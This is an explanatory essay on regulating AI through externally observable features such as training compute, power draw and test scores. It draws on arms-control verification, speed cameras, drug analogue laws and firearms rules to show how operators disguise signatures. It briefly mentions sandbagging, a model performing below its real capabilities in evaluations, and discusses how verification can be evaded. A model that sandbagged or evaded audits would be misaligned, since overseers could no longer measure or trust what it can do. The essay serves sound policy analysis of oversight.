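# Regulating AI by externally detectable features, and what audits cannot see

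## The question and the basic terms

Feature-based regulation means writing a rule about something an inspector can observe, because nobody can directly measure what the rule is meant to restrict. For example, a legislator may want to restrict an AI system's ability to break into computer networks or to guide the making of a pathogen, but no instrument can measure such an ability directly. An inspector can observe how many chips a company has bought, how much electricity its data centre draws, or how a system answers a set of test questions. The drafters therefore write the rule about one of these features and hope that it goes along with the ability. But the developer decides most of the system's visible features, and can sometimes change one of them while the system works as before.

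The target of a rule is the capability, activity or property that the rule is meant to restrict. A signature is a feature that an outside party can observe and that a rule or monitor uses as evidence of the target. A behaviour-preserving change alters an observed feature of a system but leaves its outputs and abilities the same or nearly the same. The verifier is the auditor, regulator or foreign state that checks compliance rather than simply trusting the operator.

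### A speed limit and a camera

A speed limit enforced by a camera at a known place illustrates all four terms. The target is the speed of cars along the whole road. The signature is their speed at the camera, which the police, as verifier, record. A driver who brakes for the camera and then speeds up again has made a behaviour-preserving change, because the recorded speed is lawful but the journey takes hardly any longer.

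Drivers, for example, slow down mainly where a camera measures their speed. *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) reports speeds on two Flemish motorways before and after a camera was installed, at five points from 3 km upstream of it to 3.8 km downstream. At the cameras, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds that a driver exceeded the 120 km/h limit fell by 80%. Speeds hardly fell before or beyond the cameras, so a graph of speed against distance is V-shaped. An agency that looked only at its camera records would have judged the cameras a large success.

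Elvik named the pattern the "kangaroo effect" in 1997, according to Marciano (2015). It also occurs in cities. In *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2024) put GPS recorders in drivers' own cars in Curitiba, Brazil. They found the same pattern, and mean speed around the cameras fell by only 0.69 km/h, but their final sample was small (13 drivers, 116 trips). They also cite an earlier study in which 40% of drivers were speeding 200 m past a camera, compared with 33.6% on similar roads without one. The cameras may not have caused that difference, since authorities tend to put them where people already drive fast.

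The cost of disguise is what someone must give up, in money, time or performance, to remove the signature while keeping the target. For the driver, it is a few seconds. Average-speed control raises this cost by recording a car's average speed over an entire stretch of road, so a driver can get a lawful reading only by taking a lawful amount of time to cover it. A driver can still speed through the first half and go slowly through the second, but gains little by doing so. *Automated section speed control on motorways* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) evaluated this system and found favourable effects upstream and downstream of the controlled section as well.

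Another remedy is to hide the camera so that drivers don't know where to brake. Marciano cites evidence that covert enforcement may reduce collisions and average speeds more than visible cameras do. Keeping test questions secret is a similar remedy when examining AI systems.

### Models, training and access

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of a great many simple connected units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. They are the main factor in what the model does with a given input, so a copy of the weights is, for most purposes, a copy of the model.

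Training is the process that produces a model's weights. An algorithm runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The first stage of training requires by far the most computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Inference is the use of a model after training, for instance when somebody asks it to plan a trip.

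Two further techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, change what a model can do without repeating the first stage of training. Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model on new data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful generally. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model. After either step, the record of the original training run is a poorer guide to what the model can do.

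How much a verifier can learn also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes its basic terms for levels of access from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only give a system inputs and study the outputs. An auditor with white-box access has full access to the system, and can inspect its weights and the internal activity that an input produces, and fine-tune the model to see what emerges. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. The paper adds a category of its own, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

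Outsiders usually start with very little of this. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defines a closed model in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as one that people can reach only through the developer's interface or an approved connection to it. Behind that interface there may be several models and filters that block certain questions or answers. A refusal may therefore come from a filter, so it reveals little about what the model underneath could do.

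### Detection, false alarms and rare violations

A test's detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on software that monitors the output of language models, considers the two corresponding errors, which are flagging a safe text and failing to flag an unsafe one. Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. For a test of given accuracy, moving that threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

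Neither rate tells a regulator how likely a flagged party is to be guilty, because that also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 data centres, 10 of which are running forbidden training, with a test that flags 90% of violators and 5% of everybody else. The test catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 50 of the 990 innocent sites, so out of 59 alarms some 50 are false, and a flagged site has only a 15% chance of being a violator. The same test gives very different results as the number of violators changes:

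| Violators among 1,000 sites | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | about 50 | 2% |

If b is the share of violators in the population, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better detection hardly helps. With 10 violators, a test that caught all of them would raise the share of real alarms only from 15% to 17%. To make even half of the alarms real, the verifier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to a little under 1%.

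The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) does this arithmetic for the screening of American security staff. If 20 of 10,000 employees are serious violators, a lie detector set to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 loyal employees, or a hundred false accusations for each correct one. This calculation assumes a test more accurate than the council expected any polygraph to be in the field. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail a test of the same quality are guilty. The council found that the rarity of the offence matters more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about the automated mass screening of travellers, and argues that European courts and lawmakers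 have trouble taking it into account.

Such an alarm can justify further investigation, but hardly a penalty. If a second test has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, running it on the 59 flagged sites leaves about 8 violators and 2 or 3 innocent sites, so roughly three in four of the remaining alarms are correct. Independence is hard to achieve because an innocent site whose work resembles training will probably still resemble it when tested again, so the second test has to measure a different feature. The verifier can also test fewer sites, starting with those that other evidence has already made suspect.

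Established inspectorates work with odds like these. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and gives the example of a check on fresh reactor fuel that has a 50% probability of detecting gross defects. Moderate odds of detection can still deter a state that has much to lose from early discovery.

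*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates proposed verification methods by how often they raise false alarms and how likely they are to quickly detect a violation by "a highly motivated major government". The choice of opponent matters because a detection rate measured on ordinary training runs, whose operators hide nothing, may be quite wrong for an operator who knows the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts classifying what AI chips are doing in this adversarial setting among the core difficulties of verification.

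### Two ways for a signature to fail

Some errors are measurement errors. A speed camera may misread a number plate, and a better camera fixes that. But when a driver brakes for the camera, the rule fails even though the camera measures the speed correctly, because the driver's speed at that spot no longer indicates their speed on the rest of the road. A better instrument cannot repair a broken link between signature and target. The link can break in two directions.

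A target can be present without its signature. Sometimes the developer has removed the signature on purpose, and how often this happens depends on how much money and effort disguise takes. The signature can also be absent without anyone hiding it. A rule based on very large training runs will miss a model that acquired its abilities by distillation (training on another model's outputs), even if the new model's developer had never heard of the rule. USCC judges that Chinese laboratories have in effect got round American export controls on advanced chips by training on the outputs of American models.

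A signature can also be present where the target is absent. A large scientific simulation keeps many chips busy but has nothing to do with AI, and a model trained with a great deal of computation can turn out mediocre. These false positives burden innocent developers, and if violations are rare, they burden many developers for each violator the rule catches. The verifier's inspectors may also waste time on harmless sites.

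Drafters can trade one failure for the other, as a test's operator does by moving its threshold. A rule that covers smaller training runs misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones. Only a signature more closely tied to the target reduces both failures at once, as average-speed control does on the motorway.

The signatures available for AI fail in quite different ways. Several laws already set thresholds on training compute, which measures a resource that went into the model and so misses abilities that came from elsewhere, including extra computation at the time of use. Power draw and chip activity are physical traces of computation that may reveal an undeclared training run, but other heavy computing can look similar. A mark that identifies a particular model is evidence of where the model came from, but someone may be able to remove it or copy it onto another model without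 affecting what either can do.

Answers to an auditor's questions and scores on standard tests come closer to measuring the ability itself, but they can overstate or understate it. A developer who trains a model on the test questions gets a high score even if the model lacks the ability, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. They call it sandbagging when a model or system performs below its real capabilities in an evaluation. A model's weights and internal activity are the hardest of these features for an outsider to examine, because the developer must agree to give access or be compelled by law.

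## Features tied to function and features that are only labels

A signature's reliability depends on what its owner loses by changing it. A function-tied feature is impossible, or very hard, to change without also changing what the system can do. A label is a feature added for recognition, which its owner can remove or somebody else can copy without affecting how the system works. The number of axles on a lorry is tied to the load it can carry, whereas the company name on its side is a label.

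Arms control negotiators faced this distinction in the 1970s, when they relied mainly on satellites to check what the other side had built. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, also restricted what the weapons could do, so both sides needed ways to tell similar-looking weapons apart.

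### Heavy bombers in SALT II

SALT II capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400 in total, and at 2,250 from 1981, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A lower combined limit of 1,320 applied to launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, together with heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles (pilotless flying weapons) with a range above 600 km. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites.

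The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) counted every bomber of a listed type as a heavy bomber. It listed the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. But air forces also use bomber airframes for other work, such as refuelling, so the two governments added a Fourth Agreed Statement on exceptions. Its three clauses appear beneath the treaty's definitions.

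Under clause (a), an airplane that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber did not count if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. An attached definition required the other side to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, if necessary with the owner's cooperation. The word "tanker" painted on a wing would be visible from far away but would not qualify, because the airplane could still drop bombs.

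Clause (b) applied the same test to bombers that would otherwise count as carriers of long-range cruise missiles, but made an exception for the types of heavy bomber that already existed. A B-52 without cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from a B-52 with them. For ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, clause (c) repeated both the test and the exception.

The text gives no reason for the looser standard, but an exclusion under clause (b) had a smaller effect. An airplane excluded under clause (a) did not count toward the overall limit of 2,250, while a B-52 excluded under clause (b) still counted toward that limit as a heavy bomber and was exempt only from the ceiling of 1,320.

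Negotiators also accepted purely external design features as enough to distinguish short-range cruise missiles from long-range ones, and unarmed pilotless aircraft from cruise missiles. Other rules supported these distinctions. Once one cruise missile of a type had flown more than 600 km in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range, and neither side could convert unarmed pilotless aircraft into long-range cruise missiles.

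The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties instead agreed that the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95, was another type of airplane in its existing configuration, and that the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply to it. They settled its status by declaration, though the functional test might have led to the opposite result.

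### Wing fairings on the B-52

The United States used the looser standard for its own cruise-missile carriers. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from the auditors of Congress to the Secretary of Defense, describes the "strakelets" that marked each converted B-52G. These were aerodynamic fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. According to AirVectors, a website on military aircraft, they were there so that reconnaissance satellites could recognize the converted planes. Without a visible difference, converting a single B-52G would have made every B-52G count as a carrier, including the 67 that the Air Force did not plan to convert.

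The fairings on the B-52G were mostly a label, but they also held enlarged air inlets that cooled equipment, some of it for the cruise missiles. They would have been only a label on the later B-52H, which Air Force engineers confirmed did not need them for cooling. The Air Force still planned to spend $35 million on fairings for all 96 B-52Hs, about $365,000 each. GAO objected that larger engines already distinguished the B-52H, and that a special marking might cost less if the treaty required any marking at all. If a simple marking can replace a feature, the feature's value as evidence comes from the owner's declaration and depends little on the aircraft's abilities.

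Soviet analysts could tell from the fairings which aircraft the United States had declared as carriers, but they could not conclude that a B-52G without fairings had no cruise missiles. To conclude that, they needed other intelligence and some trust in Article XV of the treaty, which forbade deliberate concealment. Still, both sides could keep an exact count of declared carriers. The United States had never ratified the treaty, but Time reported that the 131st B-52 with cruise missiles took the country over the treaty's ceiling of 1,320.

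The later START I treaty relied on a mixture of features. The U.S. Department of Defense lists two that identify a B-1 bomber as not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The bomber has no large blade antenna on top of the fuselage, and it has either five or seven attachment joints for external pylons on each side. The joints affect what the aircraft can carry externally, but the antenna's connection to the aircraft's weapons is less obvious.

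### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 posed a harder identification problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and had a range of up to 5,000 km. It did not cover the newer SS-25, which carried one warhead and had a range of 10,500 km. Both missiles travelled in canisters on mobile launchers, and the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* describes them as quite similar from the outside.

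Their first stages looked alike as well. Article VI of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, published by the U.S. State Department, let each side produce a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as it had no other such stage. The second stages differed in length by only 20 cm, measuring 2.87 m on the SS-20 and 3.07 m on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history.

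Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25. They could weigh, measure and image any departing railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an open canister of their choice. The two governments disputed how much the imaging could record. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, three railcars left without an X-ray scan in March 1990 before the governments agreed on procedures.

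The inspectors measured neutrons at missile bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the method. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. At later inspections the team measured the fast neutrons outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50%, the Soviet hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings.

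Such a wide margin was workable because the two missiles differed so much. If neutron output is roughly proportional to the number of warheads, three warheads emit about 200% more neutrons than one, so a fairly large measurement error does not matter.

But the INF Treaty restricted range, which a neutron detector cannot measure. The reading depended on the number of warheads, which happened to differ between these two missiles. A government could in principle have put a single warhead on an SS-20, but it would have given up two thirds of the missile's warheads, and inspectors could still have opened a canister at random. The treaty also counted any canister of the type used to launch an SS-20 as a complete missile unless its owner could satisfy the other side that no such missile was inside.

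### When disguise pays

Computer scientists study the same problem as strategic classification, in which people know the rule used to judge them and can adapt to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each set of features x. The Contestant can then change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and receives f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes features exactly when some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the original features.

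In regulation, the Jury is whoever drafts the rule, and the Contestant is a developer. The developer disguises its system when it gains more from escaping the rule than it loses through the disguise.

Hardt and colleagues give an example of each extreme. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could cheaply fill an attic with books that nobody reads. A spammer whose message links to malicious software can delete the link to get past a filter, but then the message no longer serves its purpose.

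For some cost functions, the best rule is simple. Suppose that every set of features has a cost, and that moving to a higher-cost set costs the difference. The Jury then loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features cost at least a certain amount and ignoring whatever a Contestant can change at no cost. It also has to raise that threshold to allow for the changes that people will make. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), everyone with a score of 50 or more is truly qualified, and a published pass mark of 52 gives perfect accuracy once people adapt. However, people with scores between 50 and 52 must bear the cost of raising their scores even though they are already qualified.

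Hardt and colleagues proved that with less regular cost functions, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally optimal can also be computationally hard. A regulator is therefore unlikely to be able to calculate the best set of features, but it can still compare two candidate sets.

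### Gaming and real compliance

How hard a feature is to disguise predicts whether a developer will change it, but whether the change does any good is a causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response gaming if it changes the verdict but not the target (the quality being judged), and improvement if it changes the target as well. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule produces better programmers if contributing improves their skills, but only more contributions if good programmers merely happen to contribute more.

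Improvement is the average value of the target after people respond to the rule, minus its average before. An employer wants this difference to be positive, while a regulator trying to reduce a dangerous capability wants it to be negative. For the regulator, real compliance corresponds to improvement. In both cases, changing a feature that has no causal effect on the target is gaming.

Miller and colleagues show that a rule can affect its target without mentioning any of the target's causes. In their model, a feature X causes the target Y, and Y causes a second feature Z. Somebody could game a rule based only on Z by altering Z directly. But if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people change both, and Y changes too. The neutron test is an example. Neutrons are an effect of the warheads and do nothing to make a missile powerful, but the test still constrains the owner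 if removing warheads is easier than hiding their neutrons.

Miller and colleagues also prove that any method that reliably finds rules that bring improvement could be used to work out which features cause which, which observational data alone generally cannot show. A regulator who sees a strong correlation between a feature and a capability in data from before a rule therefore has only weak evidence that the correlation will hold afterwards. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that later methods get round this difficulty only by making assumptions about the causal structure, and that several of them work only for restricted kinds of model.

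### An example with numbers

Suppose that 100 developers each have a system that a new rule is meant to cover, and that complying would cost each developer $10 million. One draft of the rule would identify covered systems by a name that the software displays. Removing the name costs $100,000 and changes nothing else. Another draft would identify them by how much memory they need while running. A developer can reduce the memory and keep the capability, but this takes redesign and makes the system slower. Suppose that the cost of reducing the memory is spread evenly across the developers, from zero to $50 million.

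Under the first draft, all 100 developers remove the name. Under the second, only the 20 whose redesign costs less than $10 million go through with it. The other 80 comply, or give up the capability if that is cheaper still. The table varies the assumptions, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Feature and circumstances | Gain from escaping the rule | Cost of disguise | Developers who disguise |
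|---|---|---|---|
| Name, no penalty for removal | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Name, 30% chance of a $50 million fine | 10 | 15.1 (expected) | 0 |
| Memory use | 10 | 0 to 50 | 20 |
| Memory use, after a technical advance halves the cost | 10 | 0 to 25 | 40 |
| Memory use, when the rule costs four times as much | 40 | 0 to 50 | 80 |

The developers in this example care only about expected costs, and each knows its own. A company that fears for its reputation would use disguise less often, while a government that sees the capability as vital to its security would use it more.

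### Hard cases

Advances in technology can weaken the tie between a feature and its function, as in the fourth row of the table. A bomber's range once depended on how much fuel it could take off with, which an analyst could estimate from its size. In-flight refuelling then gave smaller bombers intercontinental reach without making them larger. A rule based on a function-tied feature therefore needs periodic review to check that the feature still indicates the function.

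Labels can be good evidence when something protects them from being faked. A number plate has no effect on how a car drives, but police forces rely on the plates that speed cameras read because they can punish drivers who use false ones. The second row of the table shows the same effect, which depends on a real chance of being caught. Cryptography can also protect labels by making some marks very hard to forge. Even with these protections, an unlabelled system may still be harmful, just as a B-52G without fairings might still have carried cruise missiles.

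A feature can be necessary for a capability without being sufficient for it. A heavy bomber must be able to fly far, but an airplane that can fly far may be a tanker. Clause (a) therefore let an owner remove an airplane from the count by showing that it lacked something a heavy bomber needs, but never required the other side to prove that an airplane with all the necessary features was a bomber. Such a rule misses few violators but covers many harmless cases, as would a rule that treated every large AI data centre as a training site.

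Sometimes no visible feature distinguishes what is banned from what is allowed. The Moscow Times (2017) reported on the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States regarded as a violation of the INF Treaty. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thought it had a range of about 2,000 km, probably looked identical to the Kalibr cruise missile, and seemed to use the same kind of launcher as Russia's permitted Iskander system. Under the treaty, once a launcher had fired a banned missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of that missile. If Lewis was right, every Iskander launcher violated the treaty, which he called "a treaty compliance nightmare". The United States formally withdrew from the treaty in 2019 (NTI, *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*).

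### The cost of disguise as a measure

No feature is perfectly tied to a capability. With enough money and time, an engineer could probably give a bomber the outline of a tanker or build a missile with the wrong number of stages. One could object that function-tied features are therefore no different from labels, because someone with enough money could fake any of them.

The reply is that the distinction is a matter of degree, measured by how much it costs to disguise the feature. A regulator can use a feature that can be faked, as long as faking it would cost most developers more than they would gain. The B-52's fairings and the SS-20's three warheads are far apart on this scale, although neither is at the extreme. The same feature may be adequate for a rule that costs developers little but useless for one that threatens their main product, as the last row of the table shows.

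In practice, the regulator also has to estimate how hard the disguise would be, which the developer knows better and has reason to exaggerate. Hardt and colleagues offer some evidence that rough estimates can be enough. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, assuming only an approximately correct model of how hard it was for spammers to game the classifier. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. But spammers are numerous and leave plenty of data, whereas perhaps a handful of companies or governments can build the most capable AI systems. For these developers, a regulator would learn more by paying a skilled team to attempt the disguise and recording how much time and money it took and how much performance the system lost.

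## Feature-based rules for drugs, firearms, car exhaust and computer chips

Makers of drugs, guns, cars and computer chips can change a product within months, whereas the owners of missiles and bombers needed years to redesign them. Legislators have written feature-based rules for all four products, and in each case some makers changed the feature the rule named while keeping most of what the rule aimed to restrict. The regulator then had to find a response.

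### Drugs and chemical structure

Most drug laws identify a banned drug by its chemical structure, which a laboratory can establish with near certainty. These laws are meant to control the drug's effect on people who take it. The structure produces that effect, but many different structures can produce much the same one. A producer can therefore replace a listed molecule with an unlisted one that acts on the brain in a similar way.

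American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently schedule a drug, health officials must evaluate eight factors, including the history and current pattern of abuse, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). Much of this evidence exists only after people have started taking the drug.

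By then, producers may have moved on. By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported a total of 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026), up from 1,396 in October 2025 (UNODC, 2025). Countries reported 698 substances in the 2025/6 period, 110 of them for the first time. A new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average. The number of reported substances also depends on how many laboratories look for new drugs, so it is only a rough measure of how fast producers invent them.

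A 1986 American law lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one. But they have to prove in each case that the two drugs are similar in structure and effect, and federal officials told GAO that different juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance. The Department of Justice considers such cases burdensome because of the scientific questions they raise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*.

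### Class-wide control of fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. In February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order that put a class of related drugs in Schedule I, and in July 2025 Congress made this permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The Act covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of modification, such as replacing one of the molecule's rings. A substance that fits this definition is illegal as soon as someone makes it. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it isn't listed.

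The class contains thousands of substances, most of which nobody has tested. By March 2021 health officials had analysed 15 and found that all of them had a high potential for abuse. Still, GAO gives reasons to expect exceptions. The DEA put two drugs under temporary control in 1985 because they resembled controlled ones, then released them in 1986 for lack of evidence that people would abuse them. Five of the 31 fentanyl analogues that the DEA had scheduled by name, and that would otherwise have met the definition of the class, have a medical use. That share (16%) may not hold for the rest of the class, because the DEA did not pick the 31 at random.

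The DEA defined fentanyl-related substances by chemical structure alone because otherwise nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested its effects. Health officials replied that including effects in the definition would leave fewer harmless substances to remove from control later. The 2025 Act has no fast procedure for removing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

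The effect of the class-wide order is unclear. In 2016 and 2017, police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl analogues that were not scheduled by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. But the DEA had scheduled 11 analogues by name shortly before the order, and the later figure excludes 5,065 encounters with those drugs. If the earlier figure included the same 11 drugs, as the dates suggest, the comparable fall was from 7,058 to 5,852, or about 17%. GAO did not try to determine the cause of the fall.

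China adopted its own class-wide control of fentanyl-type drugs in May 2019. American customs officers seized fentanyl or its analogues arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018 and 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. TalkingDrugs' *Orphines* argues that the Chinese ban also encouraged producers to look for new substances, and they settled on nitazenes, a separate family of potent opioids.

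China banned the nitazenes as a class in July 2025. *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats*, an alert from the American forensic research centre CFSRE, reports that they declined in late 2025 and that a third family, the orphines, replaced them. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) also thinks the ban is the likely reason for the rise in orphine reports. Its *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes producers as following a "reactive replacement strategy". But according to UNODC (2026), the most commonly reported orphine, cychlorphine, had been spreading since 2024, so the ban can't be the whole explanation. UNODC counts 78 deaths in which laboratories found cychlorphine. The British government's drug advisers have now recommended a class-wide definition for the orphines too.

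### The British ban on psychoactive effects

The United Kingdom tried to end this cycle with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect. According to the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 guidance for retailers*, a substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the nervous system and so affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state. Sellers can therefore no longer avoid the ban by changing a drug's structure while preserving its effect. But coffee and beer also meet the definition, so the Act has to exempt foods, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. The guidance also warns that shopkeepers may struggle to tell whether the Act covers a product.

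The exemptions soon led to inconsistent results in court. In August 2017, judges in two Crown Court trials ruled that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was exempt as a medicinal product, and the defendants went free, as Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports. Other defendants had already been convicted of supplying the same gas. The Court of Appeal then held that canisters made for use with food are not medicinal products, according to 25 Bedford Row's *Nitrous Oxide canisters for food use are not a "medicinal product"* (2017). In 2018 it ruled that an indirect effect on the nervous system counts as a psychoactive effect. Parliament put nitrous oxide under the older, name-based drug law in 2023.

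The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended open sales. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the new drugs. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, but street dealers became the main source for many users, and synthetic cannabinoids remained common in prisons and among homeless people. Deaths linked to the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, the review had no comparison group and could not firmly attribute any of these changes to the Act.

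New substances also kept appearing, although the forensic evidence comes from few samples. The Home Office suggests two reasons. The older law carries heavier penalties, so dealers still gain by selling something that only the 2016 Act covers. Producers also serve a world market, in which most countries still ban drugs by structure. Critics writing in The Conversation's *We predicted banning legal highs wouldn't work* had expected both the confusion over the definition and a shift in use towards prisoners and homeless people.

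### The athlete's own blood as the standard

Sport faced a similar problem with doping. Laboratories traditionally test athletes' urine or blood for banned substances, so they can catch only the substances they know how to find. In 2003, American anti-doping officials learned of a steroid called THG only because a coach sent them a used syringe. The rules already banned unlisted steroids that resembled listed ones, but the standard test did not detect THG.

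The Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, looks for the effects of doping on the body. The blood part of the passport records values such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of young red blood cells. Software uses an athlete's earlier results to calculate that person's expected range, and flags a profile if natural variation would produce such a result no more than once in 100 times. The athlete can switch to a new drug, but the reason for taking it is to change the blood, so avoiding that change means giving up much of the benefit.

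Some clean profiles will also raise a flag, so a flag only starts a case. Experts then review the profile, and three of them must agree that the likely explanation is doping rather than, for instance, illness or altitude training.

Small doses of a banned drug can leave an athlete's blood values within their normal range. In a 2011 study, Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cells, for up to 12 weeks. The athlete biological passport software flagged none of them, even though their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%. Anti-doping agencies still test for substances alongside the passport.

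### Firearms and the features test

Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years in September 1994. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The law named some models and added a features test for the rest. A semiautomatic rifle that accepted a detachable magazine (the container that feeds ammunition into the gun) was illegal if it had at least two of five features:

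- a folding or telescoping stock
- a protruding pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

A separate provision banned new magazines that held more than 10 rounds.

Manufacturers removed features until their guns complied with the federal assault weapons ban. According to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), the maker of the banned TEC-9 pistol brought out the AB-10 (for "after ban"), which was identical except that it lacked the threaded barrel and barrel shroud. Colt sold a version of its banned AR-15 rifle that kept only one listed feature, the pistol grip. Both guns could still take the large magazines made for their predecessors. An earlier draft of the law would have banned "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped that phrase to win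 more votes.

Opponents of the ban called the listed features largely cosmetic, because the guns worked like any other semiautomatic. Supporters answered that pistol grips and barrel shrouds help a shooter control rapid fire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. Koper and colleagues mostly agree with the opponents that the features have little to do with how the weapons operate. But they consider a large magazine arguably the most functionally important feature of most assault weapons. A shooter without one has to reload more often, so a large magazine affects how the gun functions, unlike a bayonet mount.

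The magazine limit also covered far more of the guns used in crime. Before the ban, assault weapons made up about 2% of those guns in most studies, while all guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26%. After the ban, the assault-weapon share of gun crime fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied, mainly because of a decline in assault pistols. Assault rifles showed no clear decline, partly because the legal substitutes were so similar.

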